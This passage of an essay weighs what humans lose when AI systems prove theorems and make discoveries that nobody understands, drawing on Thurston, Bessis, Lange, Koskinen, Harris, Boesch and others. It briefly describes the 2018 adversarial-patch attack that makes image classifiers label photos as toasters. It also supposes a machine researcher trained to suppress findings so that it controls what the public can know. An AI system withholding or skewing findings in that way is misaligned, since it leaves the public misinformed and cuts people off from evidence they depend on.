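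Their argument about trust is weaker than their argument about insight, because readers no longer have to rely on the author's authority. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), agrees with them that believing a theorem because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". But Neal McBurnett describes in *After the heroes* (2026) how he downloaded all the formal proofs in OpenAI's October release and checked them for consistency without understanding any of them or taking OpenAI's word for anything.

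He did need to trust the checking software. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner reports that people found a spate of bugs in Lean's core checker and its rivals during 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Lean's community now has 36 checkers, and Breitner built one that is itself formally verified. A false theorem would have to get past many programs. That is arguably better protection than two or three referees provide, even if no reader can rely on her own understanding instead.

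The point about insight is harder to answer. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, told Fortune (2026) that people understand a result once it fits in their heads and they can rebuild it from its central idea. If someone tells him that 131 times 137 is four million, he knows without a calculator that this is wrong, because the product of two odd numbers is always odd. He could use the same idea for any other pair of odd numbers. Learning that a checker had accepted a file would not give anyone a comparable idea to reuse.

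*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* makes the same point by imagining that a machine had produced a valid but incomprehensible proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, a few years before Andrew Wiles proved it. Mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover everything that made Wiles's proof important. The theorem itself has few uses. The proof was valuable because it connected two distant parts of number theory, and mathematicians have built on that connection ever since.

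Formal proof is compatible with human insight, however. In *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), Filippo Nuccio argues that people come to understand mathematics better by formalising it, and that the code they write contains that understanding. Nuccio helps maintain Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. His argument supports formal proofs that people write, since they have to think through every definition, which a person who receives a finished file from a machine has not done.

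### Theorems as the wrong unit of account

David Bessis (2026), a former research mathematician, argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that if the product of mathematics is understanding, mathematicians have been measuring their achievements badly. Much of his evidence comes from his own work. He regards Theorem 0.5, from a preprint he never submitted to a journal, as his second-best result. Once he had the right definitions, the proof took only a few pages of fairly easy algebra. The hard part was sensing that something like the theorem should exist and finding concepts that made it easy to state. Other mathematicians took up those concepts, which appeared in a 700-page book.

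Bessis used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and that theorem permanently raised his standing. He calls the version of himself that solved the conjecture a "social parasite" on the better mathematician who wrote the definitions. In his account, mathematicians get the best jobs for proving the hardest theorems, get nothing for writing definitions, and lose standing for writing explanations. He traces this attitude to the British mathematician G. H. Hardy, who described exposition as work for "second-rate minds".

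A machine that proves theorems therefore competes for the part of the work that mathematicians reward, which may not be the part that matters most. The essay's subtitle is "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it". Machines could ruin the profession's system of jobs and prizes while leaving much of the conceptual work undone.

Bessis shows that concepts can be harder to find than proofs, but he does not show that machines cannot find concepts. A machine that invented Theorem 0.5 along with its definitions would have done the part of the job he admires. In Humphreys's automated scenario, inventing new descriptions is one of the tasks that machines do.

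Another of his stories suggests that announcing a result can discourage others from doing the work needed to understand it. He says his best theorem is one he never wrote down. He announced it on the last slide of a conference talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would work out the details. Nobody did, and he blames the announcement, because it left other mathematicians with little to gain from doing the work. The same could have happened if an incomprehensible proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had appeared in 1990. All the important ideas would have remained undiscovered, and mathematicians would have lost the chance to prove the theorem, which had drawn them towards those ideas.

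### Understanding in science and engineering

Mathematics could be a special case, because a theorem about prime numbers can be true without having any practical use. In *Headlines and inside stories*, the climate scientist Tapio Schneider (2026) extends the argument to science and engineering. He separates two aims, explanatory understanding and the craft of predicting and making things, which ancient philosophers called *episteme* and *techne*. He argues that whether techne can do without episteme depends on how easily people can check a prediction before they have to rely on it.

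People can rely on an AI weather model that is a complete black box because forecasters compare its predictions with the actual weather every day. AlphaFold's predictions can also be checked against observations. But engineers cannot flight-test an aircraft until it is built, and a city has to size its storm drains now for rainfall that may come decades later. People trust predictions in these cases because they can follow a chain from the inputs to the outcome, test each link separately and know where each one stops being valid. Schneider says that understanding is then useful as well as valuable for its own sake.

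He also gives an example of a proof that adds little practical understanding. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a system of about 10,000 AI agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equation, which describes how fluids flow. The proof showed that under a carefully designed stirring force, the equation predicts an infinite speed within a finite time. No real fluid does this, because the equation stops being valid at the tiny scales where the speed would become infinite. So the theorem does little to explain turbulence, which designers of aircraft and climate models need to understand.

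Schneider's test also limits his argument. In *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (2026), Jessica Hullman describes a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao. An AI system produces a cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a large clinical trial, but no human understands how the system found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking it, and critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would obviously take it. By Schneider's standard the critics are right, because the trial tests the drug before doctors prescribe it. The same reasoning applies to proofs, which Lean checks before anyone uses the theorem. The practical need for understanding is therefore weakest in mathematics, even though people have defended understanding most loudly in that field.

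Even where the practical need for understanding is strong, it only requires an explanation whose steps somebody can inspect. An engineering firm could divide the inspection among 50 specialists, none of whom understood the whole aircraft, or give parts of the work to machines. Schneider's argument gives people a good reason to refuse a black box in climate science, but it does not guarantee that any person will understand the whole explanation.

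Scientists may also lower their standard for understanding. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) treat understanding as social, which includes describing a system so that other people can reconstruct the description in their own minds. They also recommend a "pragmatic" standard, on which astronomers understand a subject if they can use their knowledge and tools reliably for scientific aims. They recall that two decades ago some astronomers dismissed colleagues who relied on simulations as not doing real theory, a criticism hardly anyone makes now. Opaque AI models might become accepted in the same way. But a skilled user of an opaque model could meet the pragmatic standard and still be unable to say why a galaxy has its shape. If astronomers gradually adopted that standard alone, they could lose the ability to explain what they study without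 noticing any loss of understanding.

### What a definition of proof can protect

De Toffoli and Duede's definition has a long-established rival. About a century ago, the German mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as what people now call a formal proof. Stepan Nesterov (2026) starts from this definition in *Can AI truly prove anything?* Hilbert's definition does not mention a reader, and the Lean code satisfies it. Whether the Riemann hypothesis is true does not depend on which definition mathematicians prefer. Number theorists had spent more than a century proving results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and the machine proof established the conclusions of all of them at once, so "empty" is too strong a word.

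Redefining "proof" would not give mathematicians their work back either. If they called the Lean file a "certificate" and kept the word "proof" for arguments that people can follow, number theorists who had hoped to settle the Riemann hypothesis would still have lost the chance. Settling hard questions was a large part of what mathematicians did and were admired for, and machines now do it too. Thurston and Bessis give reasons to think it was never the most valuable part, and the view has to rest on those reasons rather than on a definition.

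Duede's other work complicates the position further. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argued that scientists can make well-justified breakthroughs with AI models they do not understand, because finding an idea is separate from justifying it. An opaque model can suggest a promising material, and an experiment can then show whether it works. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Daniel Friedman (2025) went further and opposed what they call the "Cognitivist" position, that a discoverer must have capacities such as competence, awareness of its own reasoning or general understanding. *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?* defends a position of this kind and concludes that current AI models fall short. Duede and Friedman think that making a discovery means crossing a gap in what is known, and that AI systems can do this without understanding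 anything as humans do.

A machine could discover that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and so deserve credit for the discovery, without giving mathematicians the understanding that an ordinary proof would. Discovery and explanation would then be separate achievements, and only the explanation would be missing.

In 2022 Duede had no objection to an opaque discovery if it was justified separately, and Lean provides such a justification. De Toffoli and Duede, however, say that proofs have needed to be intelligible to justify mathematical beliefs. If that still holds, the Lean check does not fully justify belief in the theorem, which is hard to accept when dozens of independent programs can repeat the check. Their essay is more convincing, and fits better with Duede's earlier work, if they are objecting only that nobody has learned why the theorem is true. Duede's *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary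 Creativity* fits that reading because its concern is what people lose, not whether the results are sound. It argues, from two mathematical cases, that some uses of AI displace the creative use of expertise and may thereby reduce the value of the pursuit.

### If machines understand as well

The argument so far assumes that machines deliver results without explanations. A machine that understood its results and could explain them would be a more serious rival. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), the physicist Mario Krenn and the philosopher Heather Champion ask what this would involve. They agree with Thurston that answers are not enough, and say that scientists with an oracle that correctly predicted the outcome of every experiment in particle physics would still want to know how it did so.

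Krenn and Champion use a definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks that does not presuppose a human mind. On this account, people can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible to those who can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands gases knows that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside it, without working out by how much. The definition is hard to apply to a computer, which normally reaches its answers by calculating, so Krenn and Champion turn it into a test of teaching, related to Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. They concede that nobody could run such a test on a large scale.

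Krenn's own research shows how much people can learn from a machine's result when it comes without an explanation. His group writes programs that design physics experiments. One design from 2017 contained a new way to entangle particles of light. People managed to extract the idea, but such work usually takes weeks. In 2021 the group introduced a program called Theseus, which represents each experiment as a simple graph and removes everything unnecessary. The researchers could see at once why one of its solutions worked, and they extended the idea to more complex systems. Krenn and two colleagues then used AI to design gravitational wave detectors, and obtained more than a dozen designs that should in theory be more sensitive than the best human ones. After half a year of analysis, they could calculate that the designs worked but still did not know why.

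As a remedy, Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain such solutions with diagrams, new examples and exercises, and answer questions. If it worked, it would weaken the claim that machines leave the central task undone. Thurston's essay half-jokingly defines mathematicians as "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics". A good machine teacher would also advance that understanding, and the definition excludes it only by stipulating that mathematicians are human. Krenn and Champion also ask what would motivate scientists whose role had been reduced from "active explorer to passive student".

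A machine can prove a theorem for someone, but it cannot understand the theorem for her, any more than it can exercise for her. So if human understanding is valuable, people would still have to do the understanding themselves, even with the best possible teacher. This is a smaller role than the one Thurston described, because people would be learning results rather than discovering them. It corresponds to the "curriculum" position, in which people understand a subject whose direction others have set.

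### What demotion would mean on this view

If results that nobody understands are unfinished work, as Thurston's view implies, specialists can understand a shrinking share of their field's results without losing ground. In the imagined field discussed earlier, specialists went from understanding 900 of 1,000 results to understanding 2,000 of 100,000, so their share fell from 90% to 2%. But if nobody understands the other 98,000, the field's finished work has more than doubled. Machines could add another million theorems that nobody understands without demoting anyone. This reply fails if the machines themselves understand the theorems, because the work would then be finished and the specialists would be far behind.

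In *AI is turning math into a science*, Elise Cutts (2026) says that mathematicians have always been both telescope and astronomer, and that AI is changing this. The comparison supports the understanding view. Astronomers were still needed as telescopes improved because they kept asking what the images meant, and had never thought that the purpose of astronomy was to collect light.

On this view, humans would be demoted if they stopped trying to understand, and they might stop without anyone deciding that they should. Students left foliations while there was still plenty to understand, because Thurston had already proved the theorems that would have earned them a career. Machines could have the same effect on many fields at once. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (2026), Andrew Ng, a doctoral student at the University of Bonn, argues that mathematicians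 should respond by redefining their job as the pursuit of human understanding and changing how they give credit accordingly. Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants less emphasis on being first to prove a theorem and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding its "right proof rather than its first proof". Mathematicians could make such a change, since they sit on the committees that hire and award prizes, but it would have to reach students before they chose another career.

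## The view that relying on machine researchers is acceptable

In many subjects, humans could perhaps use what machine researchers find and leave most of the research to them. A patient cured of a dangerous infection has everything she wanted from the drug, even if nobody can explain how it works. Mathematicians who want to understand a theorem have more reason to call an unexplained proof unfinished. People who accept this reliance on machines can admit that something would be lost, as long as they think the gains would be larger and the risks manageable.

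### What recipients gain

Nearly everyone is already a recipient, as Hardwig pointed out, including scientists at the frontier. The astronomer David Hogg (2026), in *Why do we do astrophysics?*, gives the example of Gaia, a European spacecraft that measures the positions of stars. After the design stage, the military contractor EADS worked out how to build it, then built, launched and operated it without any research-active astronomers. Even the scientists who process the data have had to reverse-engineer some of the spacecraft's rules for selecting what to send to Earth. Hogg still thinks Gaia has probably produced more science per dollar than any other astrophysics mission of the past decade.

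Heidari and Mohseni reply to arguments of this kind that depending on people is different, because someone still has the understanding and can be questioned. This reply only partly applies to Gaia. Some EADS employees are not allowed to discuss their work in public because it relates to weapons, so astronomers cannot hear their reasons and test the data instead. A government could still order the contractor to explain itself, which nobody could do with a machine whose workings no human understands, but that difference seldom affects an astronomer's daily work.

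The other main argument for accepting machine results is that refusing them could lead to deaths. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year and a machine researcher finds a cure that nobody can explain. If doctors waited two years for an explanation, 200,000 people would die. Doctors have never insisted on such a wait. They used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without that understanding.

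Heidari and Mohseni want research to remain human-led, but they too would let doctors use a treatment that had passed clinical trials, provided that the scientific record labelled it as verified but not yet understood. In an emergency they would even let machines carry out and interpret the research alone, on four conditions: the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide democratically, the researchers disclose what they have done, and the results get priority for later explanation.

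The remaining dispute is mostly about how much to spend on explanations afterwards. Heidari and Mohseni admit that money spent on understanding a treatment that already works cannot be spent on finding new ones. They think the expense is worthwhile, partly because people who understand a treatment can notice when it goes wrong and fix it. Machines that have been accurate so far might also fail in a new field, and people might lose access to them.

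Those are reasons to keep some human experts in case the machines fail, and the number a society needs depends on how often that happens. Heidari and Mohseni accept that these reasons would weigh less if people could verify that the machines were reliable and shared human aims. That would not affect their other reasons, because they also think that understanding is valuable in itself and that a society cannot govern itself if it cannot contest the claims it acts on.

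The case for accepting results without explanation is strongest in medicine, where people need the answers and will find out if they are wrong. Hogg says that a science has "clinical value" when people use its results in ways that also test them. If biologists are wrong about how two proteins interact, a drug based on their work will fail. If a central bank relies on a mistaken macroeconomic theory, its policy will misfire. Astrophysics has almost no clinical value, apart from the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. Nobody's life depends on whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old, and Hogg warns that a wrong result in such a field can go uncorrected and lead to others.

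### When a machine's verdict should replace one's own

People who accept machine results in general must still decide what to do when one conflicts with their own judgement. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that some AI systems could be "artificial epistemic authorities". On the definition Lange adopts, an epistemic authority for a person is much better placed than she is to reach her goal in some field, such as a correct diagnosis. It must also be able to help her, and she must correctly recognise that it can. Such an authority need not have beliefs, so a reliable machine might qualify.

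One theory of how to treat an authority is preemptionism, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defended for human authorities. Applied to AI, it holds that the machine's verdict should replace the user's own reasons, so that those reasons no longer count for or against the conclusion. The main argument for it is that when an authority has a better track record than the user, compromising between their views tends to be less accurate than deferring to the authority.

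A doctor who sometimes overrules a more accurate AI system can make more wrong diagnoses than one who always defers to it. Suppose that the system answers a yes-or-no question about a scan and is right for 950 patients in every 1,000. A doctor working alone is right for 800, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. They will disagree about 230 patients, and the system will be right about 190 of these and the doctor about 40. If she always accepts the system's answer, she gets 950 diagnoses right. If she follows her own judgment in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 875 right, and 75 more patients receive a wrong diagnosis.

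Lange nevertheless rejects preemptionism, because any authority may lack information that its user has, and a machine's success can lead users to assume that it has taken everything into account. A machine that is out of its depth may also show no sign of it, where a human expert might hesitate or contradict herself. Lange adds that a user who discards her own reasons and accepts an unexplained verdict has no reasons left to assess the case with.

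Lange prefers a total-evidence view, on which the system's verdict is one reason among others, though usually a very weighty one. The user defers to the system by default, but withholds or reconsiders that deference if the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system, if there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors, if an equally reliable human or machine disagrees, or if the user has relevant evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

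Suppose the system reports cancer in a patient's lung, but the doctor knows he is recovering from pneumonia, which can leave a similar shadow. The system received only the scan. A preemptionist doctor would conclude that the patient has cancer. On the total-evidence view, she has evidence the system lacked, so she should add the patient's history and run it again, or weigh the history against the scan herself. If the system had already taken the history into account, and none of the other exceptions applied, she should defer to it.

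Suppose, in the earlier example, that the doctor's knowledge of her patients lets her correct 30 of the 40 cases where she is right and the machine is wrong, and that she wrongly overrules it 10 times. She now gets 970 diagnoses right, 20 more than if she always deferred. With a yes-or-no question, overruling the machine helps only if she is right more than half the time when she does so. A doctor who overrules it whenever she feels confident may be right less often than that.

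Lange's hope that this approach will preserve experts' skills depends on the experts having evidence of their own. A number theorist who learns from a machine that a conjecture is true will often have no independent evidence about it. If none of Lange's exceptions applies, the number theorist should defer to the machine, which in practice is what a preemptionist would do. As machines receive more of the information that doctors now hold, doctors will more often be in the same position. The total-evidence view describes a partnership between humans and machines well, but it leaves humans with little role when they have no evidence to contribute.

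In 2025 Lange thought that few AI systems met the standard for an authority, and that narrow medical-imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation came close. The standard requires a system to give users a way to notice when one of the exceptions applies, which even an extremely accurate system could fail to do.

### Who answers for a machine's mistakes

The numbers in the medical example concern reliability. Koskinen argues that science also needs trust, which differs from reliance because it can be betrayed. A climber relies on a rope, but the rope does not betray her if it snaps. A scientist who uses a colleague's data trusts the colleague not to invent them. No research group could check all of its members' work, so it needs people who are answerable for their own part.

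Scientists trust each other to be honest, but also to make good value judgements, such as how much evidence is enough when a mistake would do serious harm. A pathologist who sorts tissue samples has to balance missed tumours against false alarms, and colleagues can ask how she does it and object. When a trained image classifier does the sorting, its developers can set an overall threshold, but nobody decided how it would treat each unusual sample. Koskinen argues that nobody can take full and informed responsibility for such choices.

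Koskinen illustrates the danger with a 2018 experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, brightly coloured patch that anyone could print. When the patch appeared in a photograph, image classifiers labelled the photograph a toaster, whatever else was in it. A scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but she would probably miss a less absurd mistake, and she could not trace the classifier's reasoning to find it.

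Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, like Ortmann, think that established reliability is enough. Durán and Formanek call their position computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability comes from checking the program and its output, testing whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, reviewing past successes and failures, and consulting experts. Koskinen grants that this describes what many scientists do, but objects that it replaces trust with reliance and has no place for anyone's responsibility.

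However, people can still be responsible for how the machines are tested. If a researcher reports that a classifier agreed with pathologists on 10,000 samples, her colleagues can hold her to account if she lied or cut corners. But she can vouch only for the kinds of cases she tested. This is enough for routine work, but much less reassuring in research, where the most interesting results lie outside the range of earlier tests.

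Koskinen's objection therefore matters most where people cannot check a result independently of the system that produced it. Koskinen agrees with Duede that opaque systems are harmless when they only suggest hypotheses that scientists then justify by other means. A drug that passes an independent trial meets this condition, but a forecast of rainfall decades ahead, as in Schneider's storm drain example, does not.

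Another proposal is to treat the scientist and her AI system as a single "extended" agent, with the scientist answering for both. Koskinen objects that an ordinary instrument can be explained by the scientist or its makers, but the scientist could not explain an opaque system. She would take the blame for something she could not control. That may give her a reason to choose her systems carefully, but it would not help her find a particular error.

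Machines might one day be answerable themselves. Heidari and Mohseni note that communities decide whom to count as a responsible member and have changed their minds before. At present, AI systems do not answer to professional norms, cannot be punished as members are, and have no reputation at stake. If that changed, Koskinen's objection would be much weaker, although humans would still not know the reasons for the results.

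### Control over what people can know

Even an accountable source can have too much power. *Epistemic Domination* (2023), by the philosopher Keith Harris, defines its subject as the nonmutual capacity of one party to control the evidence available to another. Parents usually have this power over young children, because they choose the school, the books and much of what the children hear. The children have no comparable control over what their parents know. A couple who depend on each other for information do not dominate each other, however great their influence, because the influence is mutual.

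Harris gives two reasons why the lack of mutual control matters. People who can affect each other's evidence have an incentive to cooperate, and they find it harder to manipulate each other because a would-be manipulator depends on his victim for some of his own information. At present, humans and AI systems supply each other with evidence, since people run most laboratories and decide which data the systems receive. If machine researchers ran the experiments, kept the records and wrote the summaries, they would have most of the control over evidence. Humans would then be dominated even if the machines never misled them, because Harris defines domination by the capacity for such control, whether or not it is used.

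The company that owned the machines could be the dominant party instead. Harris allows for domination through an intermediary, as when a parent picks a teacher partly for what the teacher will say. In much the same way, a company that trained a machine researcher to avoid certain findings would control what the public learned.

Harris describes three harms. The first is false belief. The second is the loss of justification for a true belief. If a dominant party floods someone's surroundings with misleading counter-evidence, she may lose her justification even if she still holds the belief. The third is disorientation, in which people no longer know whom to trust or what to think. This can happen even when the dominant party is honest and well informed, because a person who realises that someone else controls her evidence may begin to doubt all of it.

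Harris argues that some domination is unavoidable, and that domination can benefit the weaker party if the stronger one is well informed and means well. In a later essay for the Blog of the APA, *On Epistemic Domination* (2025), Harris adds that researchers already control much of the evidence that reaches the public, and that this breeds resentment. Harris expects that science would attract less suspicion if it were more transparent and if people saw how much individual scientists' interests differ.

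Both remedies could apply to machines. Rival companies could have their systems check one another's findings, and anyone can run a published formal proof through an independent checker. But Harris also warns that competition between dominant parties can cause disorientation. If three machine researchers gave incompatible accounts of a disease and no human could judge between them, patients might be worse off than with a single machine researcher that was usually right. Competition helps most where an experiment or a proof checker can settle the disagreement.

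### Boesch's parallel science

People could accept machine results and still do research. In *More-than-human science*, the philosopher Brandon Boesch expects that AI systems may explore subjects humans have no motive to study and may learn things human brains cannot grasp. According to Carter's summary, Boesch proposes that humans will continue their own research in parallel, because their curiosity cannot be eliminated and they need to understand and explain.

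Boesch's scientists would study the world itself, whereas Chiang's spend their careers interpreting what superior minds have found. If machines had produced a theory of superconductors that no human could follow, physicists could go on testing their own simpler theories. They would be demoted relative to the machines, which would do most of the world's research, but they would still understand their own inquiry and choose its questions.

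Boesch defends the proposal by arguing that inquiry has value apart from its results. In Morningside University's *Dr. Brandon Boesch Publishes Essay on AI in Science in Aeon Magazine*, he says that people do not learn things or write essays "just for the final product", but because developing their intellectual capacities is a human good. This gives people a reason to continue with inquiry, but the evidence on whether they would is mixed.

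Hogg provides some of the evidence in favour. He argues that almost nobody does astrophysics to learn the answers. Anyone able to complete a doctorate in it could earn far more elsewhere and pay several astrophysicists to work on the question, which would produce the answer sooner. Jim Simons, a mathematician who made a fortune from a hedge fund, contributed to more results this way than any astrophysicist has. People who choose the lower salary must want to do the research themselves. Hogg concedes that the argument assumes astrophysicists are rational. The argument also shows only that they care about more than the answers, since few would spend ten years on a measurement without caring whether it was right.

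Boesch's own history of computing includes a less encouraging example. Human mathematicians, including Katherine Johnson, did the calculations for the first American space flights. Less than a decade later, computers did most of them for the missions to the Moon. People did this work because they wanted the trajectories, and few now do it by hand for pleasure. If much of science is similar, curiosity will not be enough to keep people doing it.

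Curiosity might also weaken. In *After science* (2025), Evans and Duede warn that science could give people more control over nature without a matching gain in understanding. They think this could reduce the curiosity that leads people to look for new questions, and so make scientists less engaged. Arthur C. Clarke imagined something similar in his novel *Childhood's End* (1953). Benevolent aliens bring peace and plenty, and people still have curiosity and free time, but basic research withers because the aliens have probably made every discovery already. Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer begin *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026) with a quotation from the novel, but they think scientists have more to do than ever.

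Hogg's account of astrophysics explains why prior discovery by machines could be discouraging. He says that nobody becomes an astrophysicist by repeating known measurements, because the work is to find out what nobody has found before. If a machine has already measured something, a human who measures it again is doing an exercise. Members of a parallel science would have to agree to call a result new if no human had reached it, which they could do only by changing what they meant by a discovery.

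The proposal also cannot depend on humans contributing a curiosity that machines lack. Krenn and Champion want philosophers to help give machine scientists the traits that make human researchers successful. If curiosity is one of those traits, machines may eventually have some version of it. Boesch's scientists would still have reason to continue, just as people do not stop being curious when they meet someone more curious than themselves.

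### Whether making knowledge is better than receiving it

Boesch's proposal raises an old question about whether searching for truth is worth more than having it. The German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing gave an answer in *Eine Duplik* ("A Rejoinder") in 1778. He imagined God holding all truth in his right hand and, in his left, only the constant drive to seek it, on condition that the seeker would always be in error. Lessing said he would humbly choose the left hand, since pure truth was for God alone. He thought a person's worth lies in the honest effort to reach the truth, and that possessing it makes people lazy and proud.

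Lessing's choice of the search for truth over truth itself is hard to defend in practice, because it comes with permanent error. A doctor who turned down a correct diagnosis so that she could keep looking for one would be wronging her patient. Lessing was writing about the worth of the person who seeks truth, not about the needs of people who depend on the answer. His choice also assumes that nobody can have both truth and the search for it. Machine researchers could supply many truths while people continued to look for others, unless that supply weakened their wish to look.

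The philosopher Duncan Pritchard offers a more precise argument in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value* (2009). He defines an achievement as a success that comes from a person's own ability, and he holds that achievements are valuable in themselves. Suppose that a house burns down because of faulty wiring, and a father tells his young son so. The boy now knows the cause, but he does not understand why the house burned down, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. He gained the knowledge by believing a reliable source, which took very little ability of his own, whereas understanding always requires the person to work something out.

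Pritchard's argument explains why an oracle's answer can leave people dissatisfied even if they never doubt it. But it is a reason to prefer understanding to mere knowledge, not discovery to learning. If the boy grows up to study electricity and comes to understand the fire, he will have achieved something even though other people discovered the principles. By the same argument, people who worked through explanations from machines could have much of what matters.

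The physicist Iulia Georgescu, in *Science Needs Scientists*, argues that scientists need to take part in inquiry. She draws on de Regt's view that a theory is intelligible only to scientists with the skills to use it fruitfully. On this view, no machine can make a theory intelligible to people who lack those skills. One of her examples suggests that scientists can take part after a machine has produced the result. In 1953 Enrico Fermi and three colleagues used an early computer to simulate a chain of masses joined by springs. They expected the energy to spread evenly along the chain. Instead it spread out and then came back, which nobody had predicted, and scientists' work to explain this helped to create chaos theory.

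If being taught something is worse in itself than discovering it, discovery must therefore have some further value. That value might come from being the first to know something, or from having given others something they needed. A perfect explanation from a machine could not provide either.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers what would remain of such purposes in a world where machines do everything useful better than people can. He uses "shallow redundancy" for the condition in which people no longer need to work for a living, and "deep redundancy" for the condition in which many leisure activities lose their point as well. Someone who gardens to have a beautiful garden has less reason to do the work if a robot can make a better one. Likewise, a biologist who wants to cure a disease has no reason to spend ten years on it if a machine will find the cure within hours.

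Bostrom replies that some purposes require a person's own effort. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a robot that carried it there would not help. People can adopt such goals deliberately, and Bostrom thinks that traditions and other people's wishes can also give someone a reason to do something personally. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Research could become a game in this sense if scientists agreed not to look up the machines' answers, much as crossword solvers avoid looking at the solution.

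Chess shows that an activity can flourish after machines surpass humans at it. Carter reports that today's top grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation, partly because they study with engines. Tournaments still reward the best human players, and scientists could likewise give prizes for the best human explanation of a result that machines had already reached.

But many scientists, unlike chess players, believe that the world needs their results, and a game could not replace that sense of being needed. The crossword comparison also suits some researchers better than others. Crossword solvers do not mind that the setter knows the answer. The graduate students who left foliations after Thurston had proved so many of the theorems behaved more like explorers, who mind very much if someone has already reached the pole.

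Money is a further difficulty. Hogg describes nearly all astrophysics funding as a gift because the results have no practical use, which shows that governments and donors will pay for research that nobody needs. But they are partly paying for news about black holes and the origin of the universe, which machines could provide. Hogg also says that astronomers have a duty not to waste the money, and admits that they cannot simply ignore a machine that does some of the work more efficiently.

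Hogg's strongest reason to go on paying concerns the people who do the work. He dislikes hearing that an AI system can do a task "better than a graduate student", because he thinks universities take on graduate students to benefit the students, not to get tasks done. If that is right, a machine that does the tasks better is not a reason to stop training astrophysicists. He thinks the people definitely matter more than the short-term results in a science without clinical value, but he sees room for debate in a science that can save lives. For example, a cancer laboratory that kept slower human researchers for their own sake would have to justify that choice to patients.

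## Can people understand what machine researchers find?

How much humans stand to lose depends partly on what they could understand. A machine's result might rest on ideas that no human mind can form, which would be a permanent limit. Or it might rest on ideas that people could learn, but that are scattered through so much material that nobody has time to find them. Better explanations or more readers could ease that shortage of time, and almost all the evidence from 2026 concerns this second problem.

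### Whether some truths are beyond human concepts

No amount of teaching will get a rat to understand prime numbers. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that humans likewise cannot understand some truths. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it can never form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and humans can grasp things that monkeys cannot, but McGinn saw no reason to think that humans are free of such limits.

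McGinn's example was consciousness. He thought that some property of the brain explains why people have experiences, and that nothing about it is miraculous. But people learn about their experiences by introspection, which reveals nothing about the brain, and about brains by perception, which reveals only matter arranged in space. He argued that concepts built from these two sources would never include the property that connects the brain to experience. A creature with other ways of forming concepts might find the problem easy.

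The physicist David Deutsch took the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls humans "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can understand. Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation. An old laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can run, if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that humans crossed a similar threshold when they became able to create new explanations and criticise old ones, and that minds beyond it differ only in speed and memory. He regards the claim that humans cannot explain part of the world as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

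This argument is weakest where it moves from computing to understanding. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, including one that checks Lean proofs, and learn nothing about why the theorem is true. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with a thought experiment about a man who follows rules to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language. Deutsch therefore needs a further premise, that a mind able to create some explanations can create them all. The best support for it is that people learned to reason about curved space and quantum states, although nothing in their evolution had prepared them to. McGinn's position has a weakness too, because nobody can give an example of a truth that humans cannot conceive, and a problem that nobody has solved yet may simply be hard.

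Machine-made mathematics is unlikely to settle the dispute, because people can look up every term in a formal proof. Each definition in a Lean file builds on earlier ones, in a finite number of steps, down to notions that mathematicians already have. A reader who unpacked a definition might still miss its point, but the difficulty would come from its length and organisation. Scientists have no such guarantee when, for example, a neural network predicts the weather. The network comes with no list of definitions, and nobody knows how to find out whether it relies on a concept that humans lack.

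Deutsch's argument assumes as much time and memory as the task requires. For some theorems that is more than anyone will ever have. In a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, no computable formula gives an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof from the length of the theorem. If there were such a formula, a program could decide whether any statement was provable by searching all the proofs up to that length, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. Some theorems that fit on one line therefore have no proof that would fit in a library. The known examples are artificial, and nobody knows how many of the theorems mathematicians care about need proofs that long.

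Deutsch proposes overcoming limits of speed and memory with technology, from computers that do the tedious parts to improvements in the brain itself. Computers can take over the tedious parts only if someone can separate them from the ideas. They also do little about the volume of results, since a person who could understand any one of a million results would still have time for only a few thousand.

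### The Riemann hypothesis two weeks on

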